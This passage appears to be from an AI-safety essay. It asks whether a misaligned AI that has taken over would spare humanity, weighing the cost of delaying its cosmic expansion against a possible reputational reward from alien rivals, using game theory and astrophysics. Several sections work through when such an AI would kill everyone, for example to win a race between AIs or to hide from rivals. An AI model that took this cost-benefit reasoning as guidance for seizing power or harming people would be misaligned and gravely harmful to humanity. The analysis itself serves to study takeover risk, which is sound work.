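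Building the swarm takes much longer than launching the probes. Armstrong and Sandberg propose making it from Mercury, starting with one square kilometer of solar panels on the planet's surface. They assume that a tenth of the energy goes into throwing material into space, that half of the material is usable, and that turning it into working collectors takes five years. Each batch of collectors powers the mining for the next. Mercury would be gone after 31 years, with most of it removed in the last four. The swarm needs less than 0.1% of the planets' total mass, and none of it comes from Earth.

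Under these assumptions the swarm doubles roughly every eight or nine months, so an AI that began with a thousand times as many panels would finish about seven years sooner. Industry on Earth could help provide that head start without making the planet unlivable. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, industry on the surface could use 2 × 10¹⁵ watts, about a hundred times what humans use now, and warm the planet by only about 1.3 kelvin. That much power is some 700,000 times the output of the first square kilometer of panels on Mercury.

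Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust the most vulnerable part of the design, and small changes to either could greatly increase the energy and material required. But even if the fusion launch needed a thousand times as much of both, it would take only about eight months, and the probes' total mass would still be less than a ten-millionth of Mercury's.

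### The cost of delay without rivals

Even an AI that is alone loses galaxies by waiting, because the expansion of the universe carries them out of reach. Ord calculates that light leaving Earth now could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light-years away. This limit shrinks by about one light-year per year. The volume inside it shrinks by about one part in five billion each year, so roughly three of its 20 billion galaxies are lost annually. The loss is about 0.02% after a million years and about 20% after a billion.

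In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) rejects a "grand strategy of haste" because the relative loss from delay is so small. A year of preparation would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by more than one part in five billion. Ord was writing about humanity's future, not a hostile AI, but the same reasoning applies to any agent that wants as many galaxies as possible and doesn't mind when it gets them.

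By Ord's figure, an AI without rivals would lose about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of its resources by delaying a month, and about a billionth by delaying five years. Greenblatt's estimate therefore holds by a wide margin in a universe without aliens, if he is right about the length of the delay.

### The cost of delay with rivals

Adding rivals takes a simplified calculation, which is not a result from the literature. Suppose that the AI and a rival start a distance $D$ apart and expand toward each other at the same speed $v$. The rival starts at time zero and the AI starts late, at time $\tau$. They meet at the time $t$ when

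$$v(t-\tau) + vt = D$$

At that moment the AI's territory has a radius of

$$v(t-\tau) = \frac{D}{2} - \frac{v\tau}{2}$$

The delay moves the border toward Earth by $v\tau/2$, only half the distance the AI would have covered in that time, because the rival also needs time to cross the extra space.

Let $T$ be the time to meeting, which is how long the AI would have expanded before touching the rival if it had started without delay. Its territory would then have had a radius of $vT$. If it has rivals on all sides at about the same distance, the share of its volume that it loses is

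$$1-\left(1-\frac{\tau}{2T}\right)^3 \approx \frac{3\tau}{2T}$$

The result is the same if the rival began expanding long before the AI, as long as $T$ counts from the AI's start. A rival that expanded much faster than the AI would at most double the loss. Real territories wouldn't be spheres. In a cube, for example, the corners move inward faster than the middle of each face, which makes the loss about 1.3 times as large.

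The grabby aliens model suggests that a meeting with aliens is roughly 200 million to 2 billion years away. The table shows how much the AI would lose from various delays, and how likely a reward worth 1% of its resources would have to be to make up for each loss. These probabilities come from the test $p \times b > s$, with $b$ set to 1% and $s$ including only the loss from delay.

| Delay | Share lost, meeting after 200 million years | Chance of reward needed | Share lost, meeting after 2 billion years | Chance of reward needed |
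|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 16 million | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1 in 160 million |
| 1 year | 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 1.3 million | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 13 million |
| 31 years | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 43,000 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 430,000 |
| 1,000 years | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1,300 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 13,000 |

The 31-year row is close to a worst case under Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions. It compares an AI that leaves Earth entirely alone, and builds everything starting from one square kilometer of panels on Mercury, with an AI that uses up Earth to launch all its probes on the first day, which no real AI could do.

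The earlier examples assumed that an AI that spared humans during a race would lose 0.01% of its resources, which now looks far too high. If the meeting with aliens is 200 million years away, the AI would have to wait about 13,000 years to lose that much. With the hypothetical one in a thousand chance of a 1% reward, it could wait 1,300 years for humanity's sake before its loss exceeded the expected reward.

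### Do rivals make delay more costly?

An AI with rivals loses a larger share of its territory by waiting. In a one-month delay, it loses 4 to 40 times the share it would lose in an empty universe. But rivals also reduce its territory so much that it loses fewer galaxies.

If the AI expands at nearly the speed of light and meets rivals after 200 million years, it gets about 30,000 galaxies, by Ord's estimate of how common galaxies are, and a month's delay loses it about one fifty-thousandth of a galaxy. If it meets rivals after 2 billion years, it gets about 30 million galaxies and loses about one five-hundredth of a galaxy. If it is alone, it loses about a quarter of a galaxy. The loss grows with the territory because the delay removes a thin layer at the edge, and that layer holds far more when the territory is large.

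An AI that wants as many galaxies as possible, and values each one equally, loses less by waiting if it has rivals than if it has none. This counts against the race argument.

This is also a problem for the reputation argument, because the AI won't know which universe it is in. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that it is alone. The expected loss from a month's delay is then about an eighth of a galaxy, nearly all of it from the possibility that no one else exists. If rivals are 200 million years away, a 1% reward is only about 300 galaxies, so the chance that rivals, if they exist, would learn of the AI's restraint and reward it has to exceed about one in 1,200, rather than one in 16 million. If rivals are 2 billion years away, the reward is larger and the chance has to exceed only about one in 1.2 million.

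So with early rivals and a 50% chance of being alone, even a month's delay could be too much for an AI that thinks a reward very unlikely. It hurries because the universe is expanding, not because of the rivals.

### Testing the assumptions

The calculation with rivals ignores cosmic expansion, which makes little difference over these periods. Distances between galaxies grow by about 1.5% in 200 million years and by about 15% in 2 billion years.

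The result would change more if the stronger side took everything. The formula assumes that an AI that starts slightly late gets a slightly smaller territory. If the side with more resources at the first meeting conquered the other, a month's delay could in principle decide the whole contest, but only if the two had started within about a month of each other. If the AI knows only that its rival's lead or lag could fall anywhere within a span of 200 million years, the chance that a particular month makes the difference is one in 2.4 billion. The expected loss is therefore about the same as before, or perhaps a hundred times larger if the AI has ten such rivals and could win ten times its own territory. The AI would have good reason to fear a month's delay only if it knew the contest was extremely close, and it can't learn that about a civilization whose light has not yet arrived.

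The result also depends on how the AI grows. While its machines double at a steady rate near home, an AI that starts late stays behind by the same percentage. It meets alien rivals only much later, when it is spreading at close to the speed of light and is behind by a fixed distance, which is a tiny part of the total distance it has covered.

### Impatient AIs

One exception Greenblatt names is an AI that acts as if it were impatient, so that a month's delay loses it much more than one part in a million of what it values. He notes that impatience also makes takeover less likely, because such an AI gains less from a future in power and has more reason to accept a deal from humans.

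Suppose the AI discounts future benefits at a steady rate, so that a month's delay reduces their value by one part in a million, or about 0.0012% a year. Over 200 million years, even this low rate reduces any benefit by a factor of more than $10^{1000}$. Such an AI might kill everyone to avoid delay, but aliens wouldn't affect its decision, because it wouldn't care about losing territory to them or being rewarded by them in the distant future.

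An AI that cares about a meeting at time $T$ can't discount by much more than $1/T$ per year. At that rate, it loses about $\tau/T$ of the future's value to impatience if it delays by $\tau$. For a one-month delay and a meeting after 200 million years, the loss is 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, slightly less than what it loses to rivals. So under steady discounting, any AI patient enough to take aliens into account would lose very little by waiting a month.

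### AIs racing each other on Earth

An AI that delayed could lose a lot if several AIs were competing on Earth. Greenblatt's second exception is a massive industrial race among AIs that can't coordinate, in which any AI that tried to keep humans alive would lose a substantial fraction of its resources. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. He points out that developing a few days faster hardly increases the total that AIs get, but can greatly increase one AI's share.

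If two equally strong AIs double their machines every year and one falls a month behind because it protects people, it will have about 5.6% fewer machines than its competitor. If they eventually divide everything in proportion to their strength, the delayed AI gets 48.6% instead of half, so it loses nearly 3% of its share. A 1% reward wouldn't make up for that even if it were certain. If their machines double every month, the delayed AI gets only a third, and it gets nothing if the stronger AI destroys it.

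These AIs could avoid the loss by all agreeing to leave Earth alone, so that none fell behind the others. They would need to be able to check early on, while industry was still concentrated on Earth, that none of them was cheating. If they couldn't, people might die so that one AI could gain a lead of a few days. In this race, sparing humanity would put an AI at a real disadvantage, but that would be true even if there were no aliens.

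### Priorities too small to act on

Greenblatt's remaining exception is that the AI might have a reason to keep humans alive but never get around to doing so. People and organizations rarely pursue very small goals well when those goals are unrelated to their other work, even if achieving them would take few resources. Planning for such a goal can take more effort than achieving it. He thinks AIs running a huge industrial expansion might be better at this than people are, but he doesn't rule out that they would neglect it. He puts the chance that one of his three exceptions applies at around 20%.

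An AI that wanted to spare humanity for the sake of its reputation would have to act on that small goal early, when it had the most urgent work to do. It would need to decide where to put its factories before their heat made Earth's surface unlivable. If it waited until its expansion was well under way, everyone might already be dead.

### What would rescue the race argument

The race argument would work if rivals were close enough. A one-year delay would lose the AI 1% of its territory if the meeting were about 150 years away. If the AI expected a one-in-a-thousand chance of a 1% reward for sparing Earth, the loss from a year's delay would outweigh that chance if the meeting were less than 150,000 years away, and the loss from a month's delay would outweigh it if the meeting were less than 12,500 years away. In the grabby aliens model, only about one civilization in a hundred meets another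 within 19 million years.

The argument would also work if sparing Earth delayed the AI by thousands of years. Its defenders would then have to name something the AI needs in order to expand and can get from Earth, but can't get from Mercury, the asteroids or the other planets within that time. The best candidate is existing factories, but an AI could leave people alive while using these factories, and could build replacements for them within years or decades.

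Finally, the expected reward could be close to zero. If rivals attack everyone they meet, or punish restraint about as often as they reward it, $p \times b$ could fall below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and a month would be too long to wait. But if there is no reward at all, any delay is too long, and the AI would use up Earth even if it expected no rivals.

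## Game theory on whether hostility makes reputation worthless

A good reputation is useless to an AI if every civilization it meets will attack it regardless of its past behavior. The race argument rests partly on the assumption that they will, which comes from the dark forest hypothesis. Game theorists have found that such attacks make sense only under narrower conditions than this assumption requires.

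### The argument in the novel

In Liu Cixin's 2008 novel *The Dark Forest*, the sociologist Luo Ji works out how civilizations must treat each other. His two axioms are that survival is a civilization's first need, and that civilizations keep growing while the total matter in the universe stays constant. He adds that a "chain of suspicion" forms between two civilizations because neither can tell whether the other is benign, whether the other believes the first is benign, and so on. He also reasons that a "technological explosion" could let a primitive civilization overtake an advanced one in less time than a message takes to pass between them.

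A civilization that finds another therefore can't trust it, and can't safely ignore it even if it looks weak. Luo Ji concludes that everyone should stay silent and destroy whomever they find, like armed hunters in a dark forest. He then saves Earth by threatening to reveal the location of its invaders' home to the rest of the universe.

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, contrasts Liu's dark forest, where killing is the rational policy for every civilization, with an older science fiction idea that civilizations hide because a few others are killers. The race argument depends on Liu's version, because if only a few civilizations are killers, an AI could still benefit from a good reputation among the rest.

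### What the argument leaves unstated

In *Dark Forest Theory*, Ou (2026) models the novel's reasoning as a mathematical game and checks the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies them line by line. The novel's two axioms are too weak to establish its conclusion. Peace remains possible if civilizations can verify each other's intentions, if someone enforces agreements, if strikes rarely succeed, or if the two sides interact so often that the prospect of retaliation deters a strike. To reach the novel's conclusion, Ou also needs to assume that no authority exists, intentions are unverifiable, messages are slow, capabilities can increase suddenly, and striking first brings a real advantage. The mathematics doesn't use the axiom about finite matter, which is the closest to the race argument.

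Slow messages are a weaker obstacle for an AI than for most agents. Ou notes that the problem depends on the delay multiplied by the agent's impatience, so delay matters less to a very patient civilization. An AI that cares about a meeting 200 million years away must discount the future by no more than about one part in 200 million per year. If it exchanges signals with a neighbor 2.5 million light-years away, each round trip takes five million years and reduces the value of what follows by about 2.5%. By Ou's formula, the threat of permanent war would then deter a strike unless the immediate gain exceeded about forty times what the AI would lose in each later round of war. But the formula assumes that the victim survives to fight back, and if the strike destroys the victim, there are no later rounds of war to deter it.

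Ou's main model covers that case. Two civilizations have located each other. A strike destroys its target with probability $k$, and the target of a failed strike hits back with the same chance of success. Extinction is a loss of $M$, a strike uses up $C$, and each side thinks the other will strike with probability $f$. A civilization that waits expects to lose $fkM$. One that strikes dies only if its strike fails and the reply succeeds, so it expects to lose $(1-k)kM + C$. Striking is better when

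$$f > 1-k+\frac{C}{kM}$$

If strikes use up little compared with what extinction would destroy, the last term is negligible. A civilization whose strikes work 90% of the time should then strike if it thinks the other is more than 10% likely to strike. If strikes work half the time, the threshold is 50%. Fearing extinction more doesn't lower the threshold below $1-k$, because a failed strike also risks extinction.

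A peaceful civilization has no reason to strike until its fear of being struck passes the threshold, and this limits the chain of suspicion. Suppose 10% of civilizations are hostile whatever happens. If all civilizations are alike and strikes work 70% of the time, the threshold is 30%, so no peaceful civilization strikes and fear stays at 10%. If strikes work 95% of the time, the threshold is 5% and everyone strikes immediately. Until a revision in September 2026, Ou's article mistakenly argued that fear would always grow, because each peaceful civilization would expect other peaceful ones to strike out of fear. That argument assumed peaceful civilizations strike with a probability equal to their current level of fear, which would raise the level from 10% to 19%, then 27%, and finally to certainty.

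Peace isn't secure even where the chain stops. If 10% of civilizations are hostile and strikes work 70% of the time, holding back is the best choice for a civilization that expects its peaceful neighbors to hold back too. But a civilization that has no idea what they will do, and so thinks they are equally likely to strike or hold back, is safer striking. Game theorists call such a choice risk-dominant. In Ou's model, striking is risk-dominant when $k$ exceeds half the share of civilizations that aren't hostile, or 45% in this case.

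The model also assumes that a successful strike removes the danger. But between galaxies, the other side's strike may already be on its way, and destroying the attackers would not stop it. This gives a frightened civilization less reason to attack than the formula implies.

### The Hobbesian trap

A Hobbesian trap is a situation in which two parties attack out of fear of each other, though neither wants war. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, argue that first contact could be one. They start from the view that the meaning of an utterance comes from how people use it in context. If so, nobody can learn an alien language by exchanging signals across light-years, because learning it requires watching its speakers interact with things and with each other. Without a shared language, the two civilizations couldn't reassure each other that they don't want war.

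The table shows a game of this type, with invented payoffs. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Rival holds back | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AI holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| AI attacks | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

Both sides do best if both hold back, and neither would gain by attacking a rival it knew would hold back. But if the AI thinks its rival is equally likely to attack or hold back, it expects a payoff of 5 from holding back and 6 from attacking. The rival reasons the same way, so each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do so.

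Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that contact with aliens is an underestimated existential risk and that spreading the location of an alien civilization would be dangerous. According to Dam (2026), they also caution that it might be premature to conclude that humanity should strike first.

In this game, a reputation can decide whether there is a war. The rival attacks if it thinks there is a 60% chance that the AI will hold back, but not if the AI's record raises that estimate to 70%. The trap therefore doesn't make reputation worthless, because evidence of restraint could calm a rival that would otherwise attack out of fear.

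The result changes if the rival is greedy. If the 8 in the table is changed to 12, the rival gains more from attacking a peaceful neighbor than from peace. It then does better by attacking no matter what it expects the AI to do, and it learns from a record of restraint only that the AI is an easy victim. So the race argument needs rivals that attack for gain, or rivals so afraid that no realistic evidence would bring them below their threshold.

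Greed is a weaker motive for attack if, as Sandberg assumes, owners can destroy what they have before an invader gets it. In a video, Rob Wiblin of the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours presents an analysis of war between neighboring galaxies in which an attacker would use up far more resources than it could gain by conquest. In that analysis, even an AI that wanted only paperclips would make more of them by staying at home. Fear is therefore the likelier motive for attack among mature civilizations.

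The argument about translation doesn't rule out evidence of this kind. Aliens don't need to translate anything to see a living population on Earth, although they still have to decide what it implies. And when two expanding AIs meet at a border, each one's machines can watch the other's act in shared surroundings, which is how Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis themselves say anyone learns a foreign language.

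The AI's restraint might do little to calm a rival. Suppose a rival thinks that 40% of all AIs would strike it, but only 30% of those that spared their makers would. In Ou's model, this difference changes the rival's decision only if strikes work between 60% and 70% of the time. If they work more often, it attacks either way, and if they work less often, it holds back either way. The real difference could be much smaller than ten percentage points, because sparing humans takes few resources and so is only weak evidence of an AI's character. The range in which the difference matters would then be narrower too.

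### Unseen civilizations as a reason for peace

Both of these games have only two players. In *Saved by the Dark Forest*, Jebari and Asker (2024) argue that this leaves out what first contact would imply about other civilizations. If a civilization finds another one nearby, there are probably many more that it hasn't found. Since none of them has attacked, something may be preventing attacks. If both sides reason this way, each thinks the other unlikely to strike, and neither falls into the trap. In the table above, this reasoning would be enough to avoid the trap if it raised each side's confidence that the other won't strike above two thirds.

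The weak point in Jebari and Asker's argument is that it doesn't establish why civilizations refrain from attacking each other. The AI can rely on this restraint when it expands if it comes from fear of punishment, but not if civilizations have merely failed to notice each other. A civilization's own survival is also biased evidence, because those that others destroyed aren't around to draw the opposite conclusion. The argument also requires finding a neighbor, so it doesn't apply to an AI that sees no sign of other civilizations.

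Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, proposes fear of retaliation as a mechanism and draws a comparison with the early Cold War. Some American strategists then recommended attacking the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the United States. They reasoned that if war has some chance of breaking out every year, it will come eventually, and that a later war would be worse. A military study group put such a plan to President Eisenhower in 1954. The same reasoning would favor destroying young civilizations. Supporters of a first strike lost the debate on Earth partly because no attack could reliably prevent retaliation, and Korhonen argues that preventing it would be even harder for attackers in space.

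An attacker would be working from old information. If a million civilizations were spread evenly through our galaxy, neighbors would be about 200 light-years apart. An attacker would see its target as it was 200 years earlier, and its weapons would take at least another 200 years to arrive. By then, the target might have built hidden habitats or sent out colonists. Five thousand survivors growing in number by 1% a year would reach seven billion in about 1,400 years. Korhonen estimates half that time, but either would be a short reprieve for an attacker that wanted permanent safety.

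The attacker also has to worry about witnesses it hasn't detected. Any civilization that sees an unprovoked attack learns that it has a dangerous neighbor and may strike it first. Korhonen thinks the most likely witnesses are relatives, such as colonies of the victim or even of the attacker. An attacker escapes punishment only if it identifies every important target, hits them all, permanently destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, and has no witness willing to act. Korhonen multiplies the probabilities of these four conditions to get the chance of escape. An attacker that is 95% sure of each still has an 18.5% chance of being punished, since $1-0.95^4 \approx 0.185$. At 90% each, the chance of punishment rises to 34%.

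Korhonen assumes these percentages, and no observation supports them. A full comparison would also include the risk of leaving the other civilization alone, which could exceed 18.5%. The argument mostly concerns civilizations around one or a few stars. Korhonen suggests that the prospect of losing 1% to 10% of everything might deter an attacker. One fast probe could inflict that loss on a civilization confined to a single planet, but it would cause no noticeable damage to a rival with a million galaxies.

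The part about witnesses carries over better. If neighbors fear anyone who exterminates a civilization without provocation, they should fear an AI that kills humanity. They might instead see the killing as an internal affair that threatens nobody else, especially if they are AIs that also killed their creators. But Korhonen's argument gives the AI a reason to expect trouble even if aliens don't like humans.

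### Dam's theorem about an open roster

Korhonen's argument is mostly verbal. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, asks what can be proved about such a decision when the agent faces an open roster and so can't be sure who else might act. Dam examined sixteen earlier treatments of whether one agent should strike another first. Ten assume a fixed set of players. Most of these study opponents who know about each other, and with the set fixed, facts about those opponents are enough to determine the answer. The other six include unseen agents only in games without delays, in simulations, or in verbal arguments. Dam chose the sixteen for relevance, so the count doesn't show how common the assumption is in general.

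In the model, an agent that has located another can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. The agent wants only to survive as long as possible. Time passes in steps, and the value of a choice is the expected number of steps that start with the agent still existing.

The case for a first strike is strongest when the agent knows that the other will attack it in every step after the first. Each attack is 99% lethal. The agent's own strikes destroy the other 90% of the time, and the agent has a 10% chance per step of dying from other causes. The table gives the agent's chance of surviving to the start of each of three steps.

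| | After striking | After doing neither |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Step 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Step 3 | 0.73 | 0.008 |
| Expected steps | 2.63 | 1.91 |

If nobody else is involved, striking is better by about 0.72 of a step. But there may be others that the agent hasn't seen. In the worst case for striking, they destroy the aggressor immediately, whatever the agent does, then kill the agent if it struck and protect it if it did neither. Doing neither then gives almost 2.8 steps and striking about 1.9, so striking is worse by about 0.9 of a step.

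Let $w$ be the probability that some unseen agent acts, by attacking the agent, helping it or striking the aggressor. Striking is sure to remain the better bet only if its gain without unseen agents outweighs its greatest possible loss with them:

$$(1-w)\times 0.722 \geq w \times 0.9$$

This holds as long as $w$ is at most 0.445. Up to that figure, striking has the higher expected value whatever else the agent believes about those it hasn't seen. Above it, striking may still be better, but the answer depends on what the unseen agents would do, and the known aggressor no longer settles the matter. In general, if one choice beats another by $m$ steps when nobody else acts, the threshold is

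$$w = \frac{m}{m+a(n-1)}$$

where $a$ is the chance of surviving a step in which nobody attacks (0.9 in the example) and $n$ is the number of steps after the first. Dam proves that the threshold is below one half for every choice, provided that the agent hasn't observed that either choice would destroy it and that unseen agents may be close enough to respond in the next step.

The threshold for striking the aggressor falls to 0.398 with six later steps and to 0.039 with two hundred. The longer the agent hopes to live, the more it could gain from a protector who keeps it alive in every step. Defeating the aggressor still leaves the agent with a 10% risk per step, so the gain from striking soon stops growing.

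The figure of 0.039 therefore depends on helpers who can make the agent almost immortal. If unseen agents never help, the threshold over 200 steps is 0.474. Dam assumes that helpers may exist but doesn't explain why they would want to help, and the reputation argument is incomplete without that explanation.

The threshold also depends on how soon an unseen agent can respond. Over six later steps, it is 0.398 if a response can arrive at once, but 0.768 if none can arrive before the fifth. Distant witnesses are therefore a weaker reason than nearby ones to doubt the obvious choice. An agent can suppose that all witnesses are far away, but it can't be certain.

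The theorem doesn't favor restraint over attack. The threshold for collaborating with a reliable partner, compared with neither collaborating nor attacking, is 0.459 over sixty later steps, so a case for cooperation that ignores unseen agents also fails if there is an even chance that one of them acts. Dam constructs a case in which striking a harmless neighbor is safer. The strike draws an attack from a weak predator. That attack makes a much stronger predator, which would otherwise have attacked, slightly less likely to find the agent alive, so it uses its one attack elsewhere. The agent expects to survive for 4.87 of seven steps after striking and 1.97 after doing neither.

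### What would make reputation worthless?

The theorem undermines the confident version of the race argument, which infers that restraint is useless simply because known rivals are hostile. It doesn't show that restraint is beneficial. It also concerns an agent that wants to survive, whereas the AI in the race argument wants resources.

Dam doesn't apply the theorem to humans and an AI, but humanity could be the agent that the AI has located. Suppose killing everyone would lengthen the AI's expected survival by a millionth of a step, because people might otherwise build a second superintelligence. With two later steps and the same 10% background risk, the threshold is about one in 900,000. If the chance that unseen agents act is any higher, the danger from humans can't by itself justify killing them. The threshold falls as people become less dangerous to the AI. But unseen agents might instead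 prefer humanity dead, and the calculation leaves out other motives for killing people, such as wanting Earth's matter.

Reputation would be worthless only if every rival attacked before learning anything about the AI, or despite what it learned, and no third party could ever respond to what the AI had done. Neither condition is easy to meet. A civilization can't attack something it hasn't detected, and if its strike would take a million years to arrive, observing the target for a few years first would add little delay. Lane argues in *Self-Preservation and Information* that an advanced civilization would want to gather information from inhabited planets as well as protect itself from them, which would give it a reason to observe before attacking. But a rival could learn everything about Earth's history and still not care what the AI had done.

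Even very widespread hostility might not make a good reputation worthless. Take the earlier invented example of a one in a thousand chance of a 1% reward, and suppose that 99 out of 100 civilizations that would have given the reward now attack on sight. The chance falls to one in 100,000. If the meeting is 200 million years away, a month's delay for humanity's sake is worthwhile at any chance above one in 16 million, so the AI should still wait. But if the AI thinks there is an even chance that it is alone, the chance of a reward has to be above about one in 1,200, so it shouldn't wait. Hostility can therefore change the decision when the case for restraint is already weak, even though some chance of a reward remains.

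Third parties might punish rivals that attack the AI, which would make rivals more cautious and give the AI's record time to have an effect. They might also treat the AI better for having spared humans. Korhonen's argument supports the first possibility much more than the second, because witnesses who fear aggressors have an obvious interest in stopping them but may have no interest in humans.

Strong defenses would also limit what a reputation is worth. In the analysis Wiblin presents, a galaxy-wide civilization that scatters its machines on unpredictable orbits is almost impossible to destroy from another galaxy. An attacker in Andromeda would see its targets where they were 2.5 million years ago, and its beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. A projectile at 90% of the speed of light gives up to about 280,000 years of warning, and defenders only have to nudge it off course.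 Rivals would have reason not to attack on sight, because strikes would rarely succeed. But an AI that nobody can conquer also has less need of goodwill. It could still gain from trade or from a border that neither side has to fortify, though it would gain nothing from being spared an attack that would have failed anyway.

A reputation is most useful between these extremes, when an attack could succeed but isn't so likely to succeed that everyone attacks immediately. Nobody knows whether encounters between superintelligences would fall in that range.

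### Hiding and expanding pull in opposite directions

Under the race argument, the AI should expand at full speed and expect rivals to attack whatever they detect. If rivals do attack whatever they detect, dismantling the Sun would be very dangerous for the AI, because they could detect it.

Smith points out that space is mostly transparent. By his rough calculation, seeing details a centimeter across on a planet ten light-years away would take an array of telescopes as wide as Saturn's orbit. Large structures and machines that give off a lot of energy are far easier to see, so civilizations that wanted to hide would have to avoid building them. Smith also asks who would exterminate anyone if everyone was hiding. This is a problem for Liu's claim that everyone kills, but less of a problem for the older idea, because a few hidden killers could be enough to keep the rest quiet.

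Ou's results favor hiding. Silence is the better policy if some civilizations are hostile, broadcasting makes detection more likely, and extinction is bad enough. Unlike the case for a first strike, the case for silence doesn't depend on the chain of suspicion or a high success rate. Hiding is therefore the better-supported half of the dark forest argument, and it is the opposite of racing to expand.

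An AI that took this advice might treat Earth quite differently from one in a hurry, sparing the forests and oceans but not humanity. Any aliens watching Earth would have seen oxygen in its atmosphere for hundreds of millions of years, so a sudden change could attract their attention. A hiding AI would have a reason to leave the biosphere looking natural. It would also have a reason to silence human radio and keep people from building anything conspicuous, and the simplest way to do that would be to kill them.

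Defenders of the race argument can reply that an AI which wants resources shouldn't hide, however dangerous the universe is. Ou's result assumes survival outweighs everything else. An AI that valued every star equally would expand even if it expected to be destroyed in almost every case, because it would prefer a one in a million chance of $10^{21}$ stars to the certainty of keeping one.

Their best reply is that an expanding AI may become too spread out for an attack to stop it. In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, the swarm of collectors around the Sun takes 31 years to build, and the probes leave within hours of its completion. A hunter that saw the first signs of construction and fired at the speed of light would have to be within about 15 light-years to hit the swarm before the launch. A hunter 100 million light-years away would see the launch 100 million years after it happened, and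 its attack would take another 100 million years to arrive. By then, an AI expanding at nearly the speed of light could hold some 30,000 galaxies, so losing the Sun would do little harm to the AI but serious harm to any humans still living there.

An AI that sends 40 small probes to each galaxy can lose most of them and still reach it. Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, note that vessels traveling at almost the speed of light are easy to destroy, and that hostile civilizations can arise quickly compared with the length of the vessels' journeys. They see this as support for the dark forest, but they have in mind whole civilizations living aboard such vessels.

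The reply that an AI can outgrow the danger may well be right, but it weakens the premise that rivals attack on sight. If a large AI is practically indestructible, attacking it accomplishes nothing. Two large AIs that meet will then probably be neighbors for a very long time, so each has some use for knowing how the other behaves. If a large AI is still easy to destroy, expansion hasn't made it safe. The race argument therefore can't assume both that rivals are too dangerous for reputation to matter and that they are too weak to make expansion dangerous.

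One could, however, argue that the danger is greatest at the start, because young civilizations are easier to kill than old ones, so the AI should hurry through its first decades. Aliens would then give the AI a real reason for haste, since a month spent protecting humans would be another month of exposure. Using the invented figures of a one-in-a-thousand chance of a 1% reward, the AI should refuse to wait a month if its risk of destruction during that month is above one in 100,000, or about one in 8,000 a year.

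There is little evidence for a risk that high. Life on Earth has been visible from afar for hundreds of millions of years, and nobody has destroyed the planet. That may be weak evidence about hunters who respond only to technology. But Korhonen observes that an ancient hostile civilization could have placed automated weapons around most stars long ago, and that waiting until its victims had technology would be a poor strategy. If such weapons are already here, the AI may not be able to build fast enough to escape them.

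### Could restraint look like weakness?

A rival that learned humanity had survived might conclude that the AI was too weak to get rid of its makers, or unwilling to hurt anyone. If the rival was looking for an easy victim, it might attack an AI it would otherwise have left alone. The $q \times h$ term in the test for restraint represents this possibility.

Kindness is poor evidence of weakness, though. Before attacking, a rival needs to know whether its strike would work and whether the AI could hit back. It can learn more about that from the AI's machines, the territory it holds and how fast it is expanding than from a small gap in the collectors around one star. Leaving people their sunlight takes so few resources that a weak AI could do it as well as a strong one. Sparing them also doesn't commit the AI to sparing anyone who attacks it, just as people who are gentle with animals can still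 defend their homes.

Apparent weakness can also deter an attacker. Korhonen describes a tactic called bear-baiting, in which an advanced civilization creates decoys that resemble a primitive civilization, or secretly watches over a real one, and destroys whoever attacks. A civilization can also look weaker than it is without setting a trap. A sixteenth-century captain who saw the sails of pleasure boats off a modern resort might wrongly think his warship had nothing to fear. A cautious rival should therefore hesitate to attack an AI that looks weak, particularly if the rival can't rule out witnesses.

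A rival wouldn't gain much by using humans as hostages either. An AI that keeps people alive only for its reputation would never give up more for them than that reputation is worth, which in the running example is one part in 100,000 of its resources. A rival that threatened Earth to win a galaxy would be threatening something the AI could easily do without, unless the AI came to care about humans for their own sake.

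These points make a rival somewhat more likely to overlook the AI's restraint than to punish it. They don't establish that $q \times h$ is smaller than $p \times b$, because $p \times b$ may be tiny as well. A greedy rival that picks its victims by temperament is no harder to imagine than a kind one that rewards mercy. But frightened civilizations have their own reason to act against exterminators and no comparable reason to act against an AI that left its makers alone, and this slightly favors restraint.

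## Simulations and experiments on conflict and reputation

The evidence here is indirect, because nobody can observe a misaligned superintelligence meeting aliens. Researchers have simulated civilizations that may attack each other, had language models play games of war and trust, and paid people to decide whether to trust a stranger. The players in the simulations and language-model games can represent the AI and its rivals, but none of them represents humanity. Only the experiments with people include a bystander whose treatment others can judge.

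### Simulated civilizations that fear each other

In *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, Kuusela and Roy (2024) simulated two civilizations that can't communicate. Each has a technology level between 0 and 1 that rises over time and determines how far it can see and strike. At each step, one of them can attack, hide or do nothing. An attack destroys a weaker target within range. A civilization loses 1 if it dies, and its payoff for attacking is set between −0.2 and 0.1, depending on the run. Kuusela and Roy treat a negative payoff for attacking mainly as moral reluctance.

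When attacking had a positive payoff, about half of all actions were attacks, because the stronger civilization attacked whenever it had a turn. When the payoff was negative, attacks were rare.

The Hobbesian trap appears when a strong civilization expects a weak one to overtake it. Kuusela and Roy compared two depths of reasoning in this situation, setting the payoff for attacking at −0.1. A shallow reasoner, which assumes that its opponent acts at random, attacked more often the surer it was that the opponent would overtake it. A deeper reasoner never attacked, because it assumed that its opponent was a shallow reasoner that was equally reluctant to attack and would gain nothing from attacking once it was ahead.

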